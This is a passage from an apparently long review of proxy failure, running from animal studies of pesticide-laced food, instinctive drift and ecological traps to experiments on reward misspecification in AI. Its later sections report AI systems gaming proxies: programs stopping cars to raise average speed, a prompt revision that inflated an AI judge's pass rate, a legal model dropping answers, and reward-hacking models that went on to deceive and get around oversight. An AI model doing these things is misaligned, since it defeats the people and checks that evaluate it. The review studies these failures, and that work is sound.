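The foragers' early choice of clean food suggests that they could somehow tell the solutions apart. When the experimenters moved the feeders, the bees followed the solution they preferred instead of returning to its old position. Yet *Mouthparts of the bumblebee (Bombus terrestris) exhibit poor acuity for the detection* (2023) reports that bumblebees did not avoid even lethal doses, and that their taste neurons responded only to extremely high concentrations. The foragers may have relied on after-effects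 or some other cue instead of taste. In *Absence of pesticide avoidance during chronic colony-level exposure modifies locomotor activity* (2026), bumblebees did not avoid another neonicotinoid either. The paper suggests that results may disagree because the studies differ in species, compound and dose.

So some bee species prefer some pesticide compounds, but failure to avoid the poison is more common than attraction to it. If bees can't detect the pesticide, their proxy payoff omits its harm, as in the earlier example of the learner whose failures didn't register. If the pesticide makes feeding more rewarding, the proxy payoff also rises with the dose.

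The harm to fitness is harder to establish. Li and colleagues chose doses that did not shorten the bees' lives over ten days, because higher doses did. Worker bees also leave few or no offspring of their own, so the true payoff depends on how many new queens and males the colony produces, which a choice test in a cage doesn't measure.

### The raccoon and the coins

An animal can also waste effort while working for an ordinary reward. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially, taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food (*The Misbehavior of Organisms*, 1961). With one coin, the raccoon hesitated but eventually let go. When it had to deposit two, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The habit grew worse even though it earned no food, and the Brelands abandoned the planned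 display.

Pigs trained to carry wooden coins to a bank learned quickly, then over weeks or months began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and did not get enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. The Brelands saw the same problem in pig after pig. They also trained chickens to peck plastic capsules off a slide, and about 20% of them began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

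The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because the useless acts resembled the species' natural ways of handling food. In an interview quoted in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland recalled that critics among behaviour analysts thought the couple were abandoning the field, and that the psychologist B. F. Skinner at first thought so too. The evidence consists of trainers' observations, with only one raccoon and no control group, but the pigs' behaviour recurred often enough to need an explanation.

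Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, offer one. In their model, situations that lead to reward become rewarding themselves. This is conditioned value, the reason why a dog that hears a click before every meal will work just to hear the click. After each act, the learner updates the act's value v by

new v = v + α (u + w − v)

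Here u is the direct reward of the situation the act leads to, and w is that situation's conditioned value. The learner updates w by a similar rule, based on what usually follows that situation. It chooses by Boltzmann exploration, with the probability of each act proportional to e^(βv). A larger β makes the choice more sensitive to the act's value.

Conditioned value explains why the coin becomes attractive, but not why the raccoon keeps it. Depositing the coin brings food at once, while keeping it brings only the prospect of depositing it later, so depositing always has the higher value. Enquist and colleagues therefore add a built-in predisposition to keep the coin, setting β at 3 for keeping it and at 1 for everything else.

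In a simplified version, the raccoon holding a coin has only two options. Depositing it brings food worth 2, while keeping it carries a penalty of 0.2 and leaves the raccoon with the coin. Early in training, when the learned value is 1 for depositing and 0 for keeping, the raccoon keeps the coin 27% of the time. The predisposition has no effect yet, because it multiplies the value of keeping by β = 3 and that value is still 0. As the coin gains value, so does keeping it, and the predisposition begins to affect the choice. The values settle at 2 for depositing and about 1.09 for keeping, and the raccoon then keeps the coin 78% of the time. Without the predisposition, it would still keep the coin 42% of the time, because the choice rule often tries the lower-valued option.

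The same calculation applies to the Brelands' observation about hunger. If a hungrier raccoon values the food at 4 instead of 2, it keeps the coin about 90% of the time. Without the predisposition, it keeps the coin 42% of the time, whatever the food is worth.

This raccoon's reward and estimates are accurate, and it ranks the two acts correctly. It still chooses the worse act more often, because the rule that turns values into choices favours that act. This fault is different from a wrong reward, estimate or model, and more experience would not remove it.

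Enquist and colleagues argue that the predisposition exists because it is useful in the wild, where raccoons benefit from holding on to food. Raccoons could not have evolved to place a high value on coins, which their ancestors never encountered. However, a tendency to hold on to anything that has come to predict food helps a young raccoon with foods it has yet to discover, and the same tendency extends to coins.

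Rats with access to both food and a running wheel can also develop a habit of running before they eat, which wastes energy. In the model, running has a negative value and the habit results from another predisposition. But rats also run in wheels when no food follows, so running may be rewarding in itself. If so, the habit would reflect that reward rather than the choice rule. Enquist and colleagues chose their β values to reproduce the misbehaviour, and a model with a free β for every act could reproduce many different behaviours. A better test would estimate the predisposition in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another.

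### Pigeons that chose the wrong light

Even without any predisposition, conditioned value can mislead an animal that can't tell two situations apart. Enquist and colleagues apply their model to an experiment by the psychologist Cronin, in which pigeons could peck a red or a green light. Only pecking red led to food, which came after a delay. Three groups of pigeons differed in which lights came on during the delay.

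| After pecking red (food follows) | After pecking green (no food) | What the pigeons chose |
|---|---|---|
| white | white | red and green equally |
| yellow | blue | red, about 95% of the time |
| yellow, then blue | blue, then yellow | green, about 90% of the time |

In the first group, the white light came before food only some of the time, so it rewarded both choices equally. In the second, only yellow predicted food, and the pigeons learned the task easily. In the third, food came directly after blue, so blue acquired value. Pecking green produced blue immediately, which rewarded the wrong choice.

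A pigeon that could remember whether blue had come first or second would have solved the problem. Without that memory, the pigeon treats both kinds of blue as one situation and can only learn their average value. The error is therefore like that of a misspecified model, because more trials of the same kind do not correct it. Comparing the groups makes the cause fairly clear, since the food always depended on the same choice and only the lights between the choice and the food differed.

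### Beans that nobody tries

People can also go wrong because of what they don't try. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had volunteers play a computer game in which they survived by eating beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles. Some kinds added energy and others took it away, and players had to learn which did which. A player who refused a bean did not find out what it would have done.

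Players learned the bad beans better than the good ones because they held on to mistaken bad impressions longer than mistaken good ones. This is the hot stove effect in people, except that the players sorted many kinds of bean and could also apply a bad impression of one kind to similar kinds.

Fazio and colleagues also ran a version in which players saw a bean's effect whether or not they ate it, and the gap between good and bad beans largely disappeared. Because this version changed the information but not the payoffs, the result suggests that missing feedback caused the gap, rather than a general tendency to remember losses better than gains.

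Refusing a doubtful bean can be a mistake even for someone who judges the odds correctly. Suppose eating a bean gains or loses 10 units, a player correctly gives it a 30% chance of being good, and the same kind will come up twice more. Trying it loses 4 units on average. But if it is good, the player can eat it both times it comes up again and gain 20 more units, and a 30% chance of gaining 20 is worth 6 on average. Trying the bean therefore gains 2 units on average, while refusing it every time gains nothing. Researchers can calculate such losses exactly because the game's designers defined the true payoff as energy, though energy points are only a stand-in for anything that matters to a player's life.

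### Addiction as an error that never cancels

John and colleagues treat addiction as one of many forms of proxy failure, but David Redish's narrower account makes predictions that experimenters can test. It builds on the theory that bursts of dopamine signal the prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. This is the term (reward − old value) in the simple update rule. As the animal learns to expect a reward, the error shrinks to zero and the value stops rising.

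Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly, however well the animal predicts them. If D is the size of this effect and the drug has no later consequences, the error is

error = max(reward − value + D, D)

so it can never fall below D. Suppose the reward is 10, D is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. The value of an ordinary reward would settle at 10. The drug's value passes 10 after 18 doses and then rises by 0.2 with every further dose, so a hundred doses later it is about 30.

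In Redish's account, the drug's value has no upper limit, because the drug corrupts the signal that would normally end learning. A drug that only felt 2 units better than it should would be far less dangerous, because its value would settle at 12, like that of food for an animal with an inflation bias of 1.2.

One test uses blocking. If a tone already predicts food and an experimenter adds a light, animals learn little about the light because the food no longer produces a prediction error. If a drug's error never vanishes, animals should learn about the light even when the tone already predicts the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of Conditioning to a Cocaine-Paired Stimulus*, found that blocking also occurred in rats given cocaine.

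In *Learning That a Cocaine Reward Is Smaller Than Expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that each gave a large dose of cocaine, then cut the dose on one lever. Under Redish's formula, even the small dose should have kept raising that lever's value. But the rats came to prefer the other lever, and Marks and colleagues concluded that rats can learn to expect less from a drug. The preference could also have shifted if both levers' values kept rising at different speeds, so the blocking result is more direct evidence against Redish's account.

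Experiments that offer a choice between a drug and another reward raise a further difficulty. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the saccharin. If cocaine's value grew without limit, it should eventually have exceeded the value of the sweet taste. Saccharin provides no calories, so the rats' preference for it was also a poor guide to fitness.

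The account may still describe some drugs or some individuals. Jaffe and colleagues (2014) reported that blocking failed in the rats that responded most for nicotine. However, a large but finite reward explains the cocaine experiments better than an error that never cancels. A finite reward can still cause great harm, as self-starving rats show, but an attractive enough alternative can compete with it.

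## Field studies of animals misled by once-reliable cues

Field biologists, unlike most laboratory experimenters, can count eggs, chicks and survivors, but they rarely control what an animal has experienced or which options it has noticed. Much of their evidence on bad choices concerns evolutionary traps, in which a formerly reliable cue now leads an animal to prefer an option that lowers its fitness. Biologists call the trap an ecological trap when the option is a place to live or breed.

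### How a trap forms

A bird that chooses a nest site in spring can't observe how much food the site will offer in summer. It has to rely on a cue it can sense at the time, such as shrub density, that was associated with successful breeding in the past. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, describe three ways such a cue can become misleading.

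People may make a poor site look better without improving it, for example by planting shrubs there, or make a good site worse without changing its appearance. If foresters spray a wood against insects, the leaves stay green, and an insect-eating bird that judges by greenness will still settle there. A single change may also make a site look better while making it worse, as the spray would if it also made the leaves glisten. The sprayed wood is like the earlier case in which an act became less likely to succeed but the learner's reward registered only the successes.

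Robertson and Hutto distinguish an equal-preference trap, in which animals find the poor site as attractive as the good one, from a severe trap, in which they prefer the poor site. Suppose a hundred pairs of birds can nest in a good wood, where each pair raises three young, or in a poor one, where each raises one. If all of them choose the good wood, they raise 300 young. If the woods look equally attractive and the birds split evenly, they raise 200. If the poor wood looks better and 90 pairs choose it, they raise only 120, although the good wood still has room for them.

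### What it takes to show one

Robertson and Hutto set three criteria for demonstrating a trap:

1. The animals prefer one habitat to another, or like both equally.
2. A reasonable measure of fitness differs between the habitats.
3. Fitness is lower in the preferred habitat, or in one of two that they like equally.

Preference is the hardest to establish. Many biologists inferred it from density, but a habitat can be crowded because dominant animals have driven weaker ones into it. Better evidence comes from which sites migrants occupy first, where dominant animals live, which sites animals return to, and where numbers stay steady from year to year. Choice experiments are better still, though those done in a laboratory may leave out cues or rivals that matter in the wild.

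Robertson and Hutto applied the criteria to 45 papers that reported a trap or that others had cited as evidence of one. Only eight included a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met all three criteria. A study of goldeneyes, a kind of duck, failed the third criterion because females suffered no detectable loss by using the nest sites they preferred, which were near the shore and the forest edge. Robertson and Hutto concluded that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

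Weldon and Haddad cut clearings with different amounts of edge to study indigo buntings, small North American songbirds that like forest edges. The clearings with more edge attracted older males, which were also more likely to return the next year, yet birds that nested there raised fewer young, presumably because edges also attract nest predators. This is a severe trap, because the birds preferred the worse habitat. In a milder trap, animals show no preference between the better and worse habitats. Chestnut-collared longspurs, for example, settled equally early in native grassland and in fields of an introduced plant, but they lost more nests in the introduced fields, and their chicks grew more slowly there.

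Robertson and Blumstein (2019) later reported that traps affect a wide range of animals, including important pollinators, and commonly affect threatened species. The senses and thought processes involved have received less attention, and Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, describe them as poorly understood. Among the buntings, for example, the older males had the most breeding experience and still chose the edges. Experience had apparently not taught them to avoid edges, but this doesn't show whether they had inherited the preference or learned it.

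### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies grow up in water, emerge as winged adults, mate and lay their eggs on the water's surface. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) report watching females lay their eggs on a dry road near a mountain creek outside Budapest. The usual explanations, that mayflies use roads as landmarks for swarming or mistake wet roads for water because they shine, don't account for this behavior.

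Kriska and colleagues suspected that polarised light attracted mayflies to the road. Light reflected from water tends to vibrate horizontally, and many water insects use this to find water. The researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each. The table shows totals from 24 half-minute counts of one species on a single evening in May 1997.

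| Surface | Degree of polarisation | Brightness (foil = 100) | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 23 | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | 24 | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 3% | 100 | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | 100 | 2 |

The plastic and the black cloth were almost equally dark, and the surfaces did not differ in temperature, so neither darkness nor temperature can explain the difference. When the researchers held the plastic upright, so that the light no longer vibrated horizontally, the mayflies ignored it. Mayflies that they netted over the plastic and released over another surface flew back to the plastic.

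Dry asphalt polarised light by about 31%, and almost uniformly. Ripples, stones and shade made the creek's light patchier, so a road can look more like water than a stream does. Robertson and Hutto therefore class asphalt as a severe trap. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared landings on different sheets laid on a road, not landings on the road and the creek. Kriska and colleagues saw females use both. The loss of fitness is much less doubtful, since a female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs and any laid on a road die.

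Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, studied a bridge over the Danube where lamps and polarised reflections together mislead mayflies. Females fly upstream before laying, which makes up for the downstream drift of eggs and larvae. At the bridge they flew up to the lamps, and many then landed on the asphalt below, which polarised the lamplight. They avoided the bridge's concrete, which did not polarise it. In a separate test above the river, a horizontally polarised light attracted 5 to 10 times as many mayflies as an unpolarised one of equal intensity. On the bridge, dead females and their eggs formed a layer several centimetres thick, and later arrivals laid on top of it.

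Adults of this species live for a few hours, and a female dies soon after laying, long before her eggs could hatch, so she cannot learn from the mistake. Szaz and colleagues describe the attraction to polarised light as an evolved adaptation shared by nearly all water insects. Natural selection, rather than the female's own experience, produced this response when polarised light reliably meant water, so the mistake is not an estimation error. Only selection or a change to the road can remove the harm, and the change might be fairly simple, as Kriska and colleagues saw no mating or laying above the road's paler and rougher patches.

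Polarisation may not be the only cue that matters to water insects. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* notes that these insects can also judge other properties of water, and that the relative importance of the cues is still unclear.

### Young penguins in emptied waters

A trap can form even in a place that animals have used successfully for generations. African penguins breed in Namibia and South Africa and eat sardines and anchovies. Namibia's sardines collapsed because of overfishing, and low-energy gobies and jellyfish replaced them. Off South Africa, fishing and environmental change shifted the adult fish eastwards, away from the west coast. But the plankton stayed, and plankton-rich water used to indicate plentiful fish.

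For *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap* (2017), Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues fitted satellite transmitters to 54 young penguins leaving eight colonies, which together held about 87% of the species. The birds sought out water that was cool (about 14.5 to 17.5 °C) and high in chlorophyll, a sign of plankton. They swam at about 57 centimetres per second in currents of about 15 centimetres per second, so the currents had not simply carried them there.

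How much food the young penguins found depended on where they set out. Those from South Africa's Eastern Cape reached waters that still held dense shoals. Those from the Western Cape found young anchovies at first, but as the anchovies moved south in winter, the penguins went north to areas where adult sardines used to gather and found few fish. Penguins from Namibia also found few fish.

Juvenile survival in the Western Cape averaged 0.50 before 2001 and 0.19 afterwards. Sherley and colleagues' population model tracked the observed decline when it used the lower rate, and predicted 2,531 breeding pairs in 2015. They also ran it with the higher rate, as if the young had avoided the empty waters, and it predicted 5,026 pairs. Even at that rate, the modelled population shrank by about 16% a year, instead of 21%, because too many adults were also dying.

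The tracking shows individual birds choosing their destinations, which is better evidence of preference than density is. The evidence that these choices reduce fitness is less direct. The survival figures come from earlier studies of the colonies, not from comparing tracked birds that fed in different places. The model also attributes the whole fall in juvenile survival to the trap, although other things may have changed after 2001. Still, survival fell in the region where the fish had disappeared, so the trap very likely reduced it to some extent.

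Nobody knows for certain whether the preference is inherited. The young birds probably didn't copy their elders, since adults feed elsewhere and drive juveniles out of their foraging groups. Sherley and colleagues think the juveniles respond to cues in the water, perhaps including dimethyl sulphide, a gas that forms where small animals graze on plankton. Peek, a science journalist who mapped the journeys for *Scientific American*, writes that the penguins "seem hardwired" to follow such signals. This is consistent with the behaviour of birds on their first journey, but nobody has tested it by raising penguins without the cues.

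Adult penguins, by contrast, head for waters that still contain fish. They may have learned to, or the survivors may be the birds that never relied much on the old cues. If the adults did learn, they do not pass on what they learned. Sherley told Peek that the survivors' chicks go on to enter the same trap.

### How a preference changes once it is wrong

How long a trap lasts depends partly on how the animals acquired their preference. An animal that can sample several places, judge how well it does in each and move has the best chance of escape. But *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that in some traps an animal can respond only once in its life, as with mayflies and asphalt. A young penguin has months at sea to try other waters, but it may starve before it finds better ones.

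Some animals come to prefer the type of habitat they grow up in. *Trapped by habitat choice* argues that a trap based on such an acquired preference is less stable than one based on a genetically fixed preference. Suppose all the animals in a population prefer a poor habitat, where each leaves 0.5 surviving young, but 10% end up by mistake in a good one, where each leaves 3. In the next generation, 40% will have grown up in the good habitat and will prefer it. If each animal again has a 10% chance of ending up in the habitat it doesn't prefer, that share rises to about 81% a generation later. If the preference for the poor habitat were genetic and did not vary, 90% of each generation would settle there.

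Inherited preferences usually vary, so selection can change them, though perhaps too slowly. The harm done in the meantime depends on the landscape. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) presents a model in which traps were most severe when they were highly attractive, greatly reduced fitness and made up much of the available habitat. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* uses another model to suggest that damage to existing habitats is more likely to cause extinction than the addition of new traps. One likely reason is that a new road leaves the mayflies' creek as it was, whereas the penguins' old feeding grounds are gone. On that reasoning, the penguins are in more danger than the mayflies, even though a mayfly that lays on a road loses all her eggs and some young penguins survive.

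### Parents that care for the wrong young

An animal can also make a harmful mistake by following a rule that still usually works. Male brilliant-thighed poison frogs carry tadpoles to water on their backs. When experimenters put unrelated tadpoles in a male's terrarium, he carried those as well. In *Why we need ecology and evolution for a better understanding*, a review of apparently misdirected behaviour, Mensah, Freitas and colleagues explain that a male in the wild rarely meets another male's tadpoles inside his own territory. Location is therefore a good guide to parentage, and a more selective male might abandon his own young.

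This can favour the less selective male, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 2% of the tadpoles in a territory belong to another male, and that a male gains 10 by carrying one of his own and loses 2 by carrying a foreign one. If he carries every tadpole, he gains an average of 9.76 per tadpole, even though he loses by carrying the foreign ones. A choosier male who rejects four out of five foreign tadpoles, but also one in twenty of his own, gains only 9.30. With these payoffs and error rates, the choosier male does better only when more than about 24% of the tadpoles are foreign.

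This is not an evolutionary trap, because no other rule available to the male would leave him better off. It could become one if people or a parasitic species raised the share of foreign young above the threshold faster than the frogs could adapt.

The frog's rule seems to be a product of selection, but parents in other species learn to recognise their young. Azure-winged magpies learn this gradually by spending time with their chicks. If something interrupts that process, the parents may reject their own chicks or accept unrelated ones. These mistakes are closer to estimation errors, because they come from missing or misleading experience.

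In other cases, caring for others' offspring may benefit the carer rather than be a mistake. Male sticklebacks steal eggs from rivals' nests and put them in their own, which attracts females that prefer to lay where there are already eggs. Young prairie voles that look after unrelated pups gain practice, and their own pups later grow faster.

### When an apparent error counts as maladaptive

Mensah and colleagues use cases like these to argue that biologists tend to call a behaviour misdirected when it violates their own expectations, and then assume it is harmful. They say biologists should instead start by assuming it has no effect on fitness, and call it maladaptive only after finding out how often it happens and how it affects survival and reproduction.

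How common a behavior is can change its effect on each animal, as well as the total effect on the population. Some males of the regent honeyeater, an Australian bird, began to sing a shortened song and were at first less likely to find a mate. As more males sang it, their success improved. A study confined to the early years would have found a real disadvantage but been wrong about later years. Robertson and Hutto give a similar warning about ecological traps. A nest site that does badly this year may do well over a lifetime, and a habitat that lowers survival at one age may raise it at another.

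The objection is sound for the frogs, because a single observed mistake is almost no evidence about the rule behind it. It is weaker for mayflies, because a female that dies after losing all her eggs has no later season in which to make up the loss. The error is also common in places. Earlier observers, whom Szaz and colleagues cite, recorded 1.5 million mayflies on one lit road surface in a single night. But the effect on the population depends on how many others laid in the river, which a count on the road doesn't measure. It is fairly clear how often penguins make the error, but less clear how much harm it does.

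Assuming no effect is also only a starting point, since a behaviour may be harmful even if nobody has measured the harm. For a threatened species, waiting several generations for proof could do more harm than acting on a false alarm. Long studies are still valuable because some populations do adjust. Mensah and colleagues report that common terns advanced their spring arrival by 9.3 days over 27 years.

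### A learned behaviour that succeeds

Philosophers use the broader term evolutionary mismatch for a difference between an animal's present environment and the one to which it is adapted. Some define mismatch as harmful, but *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines it as a change in the environment that prevents or impairs a trait's function, meaning the effect for which selection favoured the trait. The change need not be bad for the animal. For example, mice have evolved ways of escaping from cats that do nothing where there are no cats, but the mice are better off there.

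Cofnas lists four ways in which a trait can fail:

- It may not develop properly.
- It may develop but have no effect, as when soot darkened the trees on which pale moths had been camouflaged.
- The animal may misrepresent its surroundings.
- It may represent them correctly but respond in a way that no longer works.

A mayfly over an asphalt road misrepresents it as water. The penguins are harder to classify, because the water they find really is rich in plankton. But on the theory Cofnas uses, an inner signal represents whatever condition must hold for the response to serve its function. For a feeding penguin, that condition is the presence of fish, so the penguins misrepresent their surroundings too.

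Learned behaviour is hard to fit to this definition, because the function of an act learned through reward is to obtain the reward, and if the act obtains it, nothing seems to have failed. Cofnas answers that the learning mechanism has its own function, which is to produce the kind of behaviour that made it useful to the animal's ancestors. His example is a house cat that learns to shake its owner's hand for a treat. The handshake gets the treat, but the cat's mechanism for learning to get food evolved because it linked hunger to hunting, and here it has linked hunger to shaking hands. Cofnas therefore counts this as a mismatch, although the cat is well fed.

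Whether the handshake counts as a mismatch depends on how narrowly one describes the learning mechanism's function. If the function is to learn what brings food of any kind, the handshake is a success and there is no mismatch. This broader description is at least as plausible as the narrower one, because selection favoured learning partly for its ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. On either description, the mechanism failed in the rats that pressed a pedal for electrical stimulation and neglected their food. Pressing the pedal obtained its reward every time, as the handshake did, but it brought the rats neither prey nor any other food.

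## Experiments on artificial learners and on ways to correct them

An experimenter can write down a proxy payoff and a true payoff, train a program on the proxy alone, and then measure both. Field biologists can rarely observe proxy failure so directly. However, the true payoff in these experiments counts as true only because the experimenter chose it, and that choice affects how much some of the results mean.

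### Two early results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, the video game Riverraid and insulin treatment for diabetes. For each reward they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

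| Simulation | Error in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commuting time | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | speed measured only near a junction | yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | too little weight on health | no |
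| Epidemic | no weight on political cost | yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no |
| Riverraid | survival without shooting in place of the game score | no |
| Diabetes | health risk in place of the cost of treatment | yes, gradually |

In one traffic simulation, the program controlled some of the cars merging onto a busy highway. Small networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size instead stopped their cars on the ramp, so highway traffic never had to brake. If twenty cars are driving at 25 metres per second, and one stops while the other nineteen speed up to 28, the average speed rises to 26.6 even though the stopped car never arrives.

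Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition. Small networks behaved acceptably under the same reward, so trials with them gave little warning of the jump. A high correlation between the two rewards was not reassuring either, because the correlation was positive in nearly every case, including most of those in which the true reward fell.

Proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, while those that substituted a different quantity did so in three of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the result also depends on how capability is measured. For example, the first Riverraid proxy did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

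The diabetes result depends heavily on what counts as the true payoff. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, and priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. A patient who cared only about health would prefer the larger networks.

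*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true payoff of language models changes as optimisation pressure increases. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

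Two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original, and the original's score is set at zero. The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. A larger α gives more early improvement, and a larger β makes the improvement wear off sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

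In best-of-n sampling, d grows very slowly with the number of answers, from about 1.2 for the best of 10 to 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and would still be 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

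Larger reward models led to better gold scores, but a larger language model gained less from optimisation and peaked at nearly the same distance. In several of Pan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, larger networks did more harm. The results may differ because Pan's larger networks could carry out strategies that the smaller ones could not, while both of Gao's language models could already write the kinds of answer that fooled the reward model.

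The decline also shows that the proxy's errors were not just independent, normally distributed noise, because the gold score would then have kept rising.

These curves describe how well a small model imitates a large one. If the gold model scores a bad answer highly, the experiment counts that answer as a success. The small models also shared the gold model's basic design, so they may have shared some of its errors. A reward model could therefore differ more from real people than the small models differed from the gold model.

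### How much preference data can buy

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data led to higher gold scores, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the original system is at most

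σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The data can't identify an answer better than the best of those, and the best of m normally distributed values is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. If σ and p are both 1, the gain is at most 3.9 with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million, an increase of less than 40%.

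The formula matches Gao and colleagues' result that early gains grow with the square root of the divergence. It also suggests how far to optimise, with K growing roughly as the logarithm of the amount of data. But it gives only an upper bound, which levels off, and does not describe how quickly a poorly fitted proxy will make things worse beyond that point.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results (R²) and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. The test is larger than the one in 2022, but it still uses a model in place of people.

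### Three ways to reach the same error

Developers can optimise a language model by retraining it, selecting among its answers, or revising a stored prompt that it reads before every task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reviews all three methods and compares them in an exact calculation with five possible answers. Before optimisation, the average true quality is 0.31. Of the two proxies for quality, one overrates two rare, poor answers, and the other overrates a worthless answer that makes up half of the original output.

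| Method | Proxy overrates rare answers | Proxy overrates the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | falls to 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 | falls towards 0 |
| Revised prompt | ends at 0.60 | falls to 0.04 |

The first proxy gives the familiar curve. With the second, quality falls from the start, and picking the best of eight answers lowers it to 0.003. This calculation replaces the prompt with a mathematical stand-in that can shift the answers only a limited amount in one direction. That limit keeps it from producing the rare answers very often, but does not protect against an error in an answer the system already gives half the time.

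Wahi cites a production system in which a prompt revision exploited a proxy by adopting the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so the proxy gain came without a measured loss, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

### A legal model that stopped answering

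In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. The model had to end each response with the line "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

| Measure, over 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, counting a missing answer as wrong | 50.0% | 7.2% |
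| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Nearly all the lost accuracy came from missing answers. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but they acknowledge a simpler explanation, that many responses may have been cut off before the model reached its answer. The answer had to come last, the software stopped every response at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and after training most responses reached that limit. Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would show how often it would have answered.

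Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under any such proxy. The proof assumes that an answer line has no effect on the features that earn reward. But then the model gains nothing by leaving the line out, so abstaining earns only the same reward as answering at equal length. The token limit makes abstaining better, because an answer line uses tokens that could otherwise earn a reward for length.

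The results give little evidence about whether the model lost any legal skill. Its accuracy was no better than chance to begin with, and the 65.7% afterwards comes from only about 35 answers. In a smaller test, accuracy among answered questions fell to one in five. The experiment also used only one model and one training run.

Sahoo and Shenk designed a separate monitoring score to detect responses that looked impressive without being correct, but they built it from the same features as the proxy. After training, nearly all responses scored close to the maximum on it, so it no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

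### Effects on other behaviour

A faulty reward may also cause harm outside the task in which it applied. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models that had learned to exploit their training rewards also misbehaved in other situations. In a review, Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that apparently harmless shortcuts can lead to deception and attempts to get around oversight, and that such behaviour can survive later safety training.

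Their explanation is that the model learns a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task and satisfying only the evaluator. That strategy would carry over to any task with an evaluator.

A misspecified payoff alone cannot explain this spread, because the model may never have been rewarded for the new misbehaviour. The spread more closely resembles goal misgeneralisation. The general strategy may be the wrongly learned goal, but bad behaviour elsewhere doesn't by itself show that the model represents its evaluator in this way. The model might instead have learned a looser association between cheating and other misconduct.

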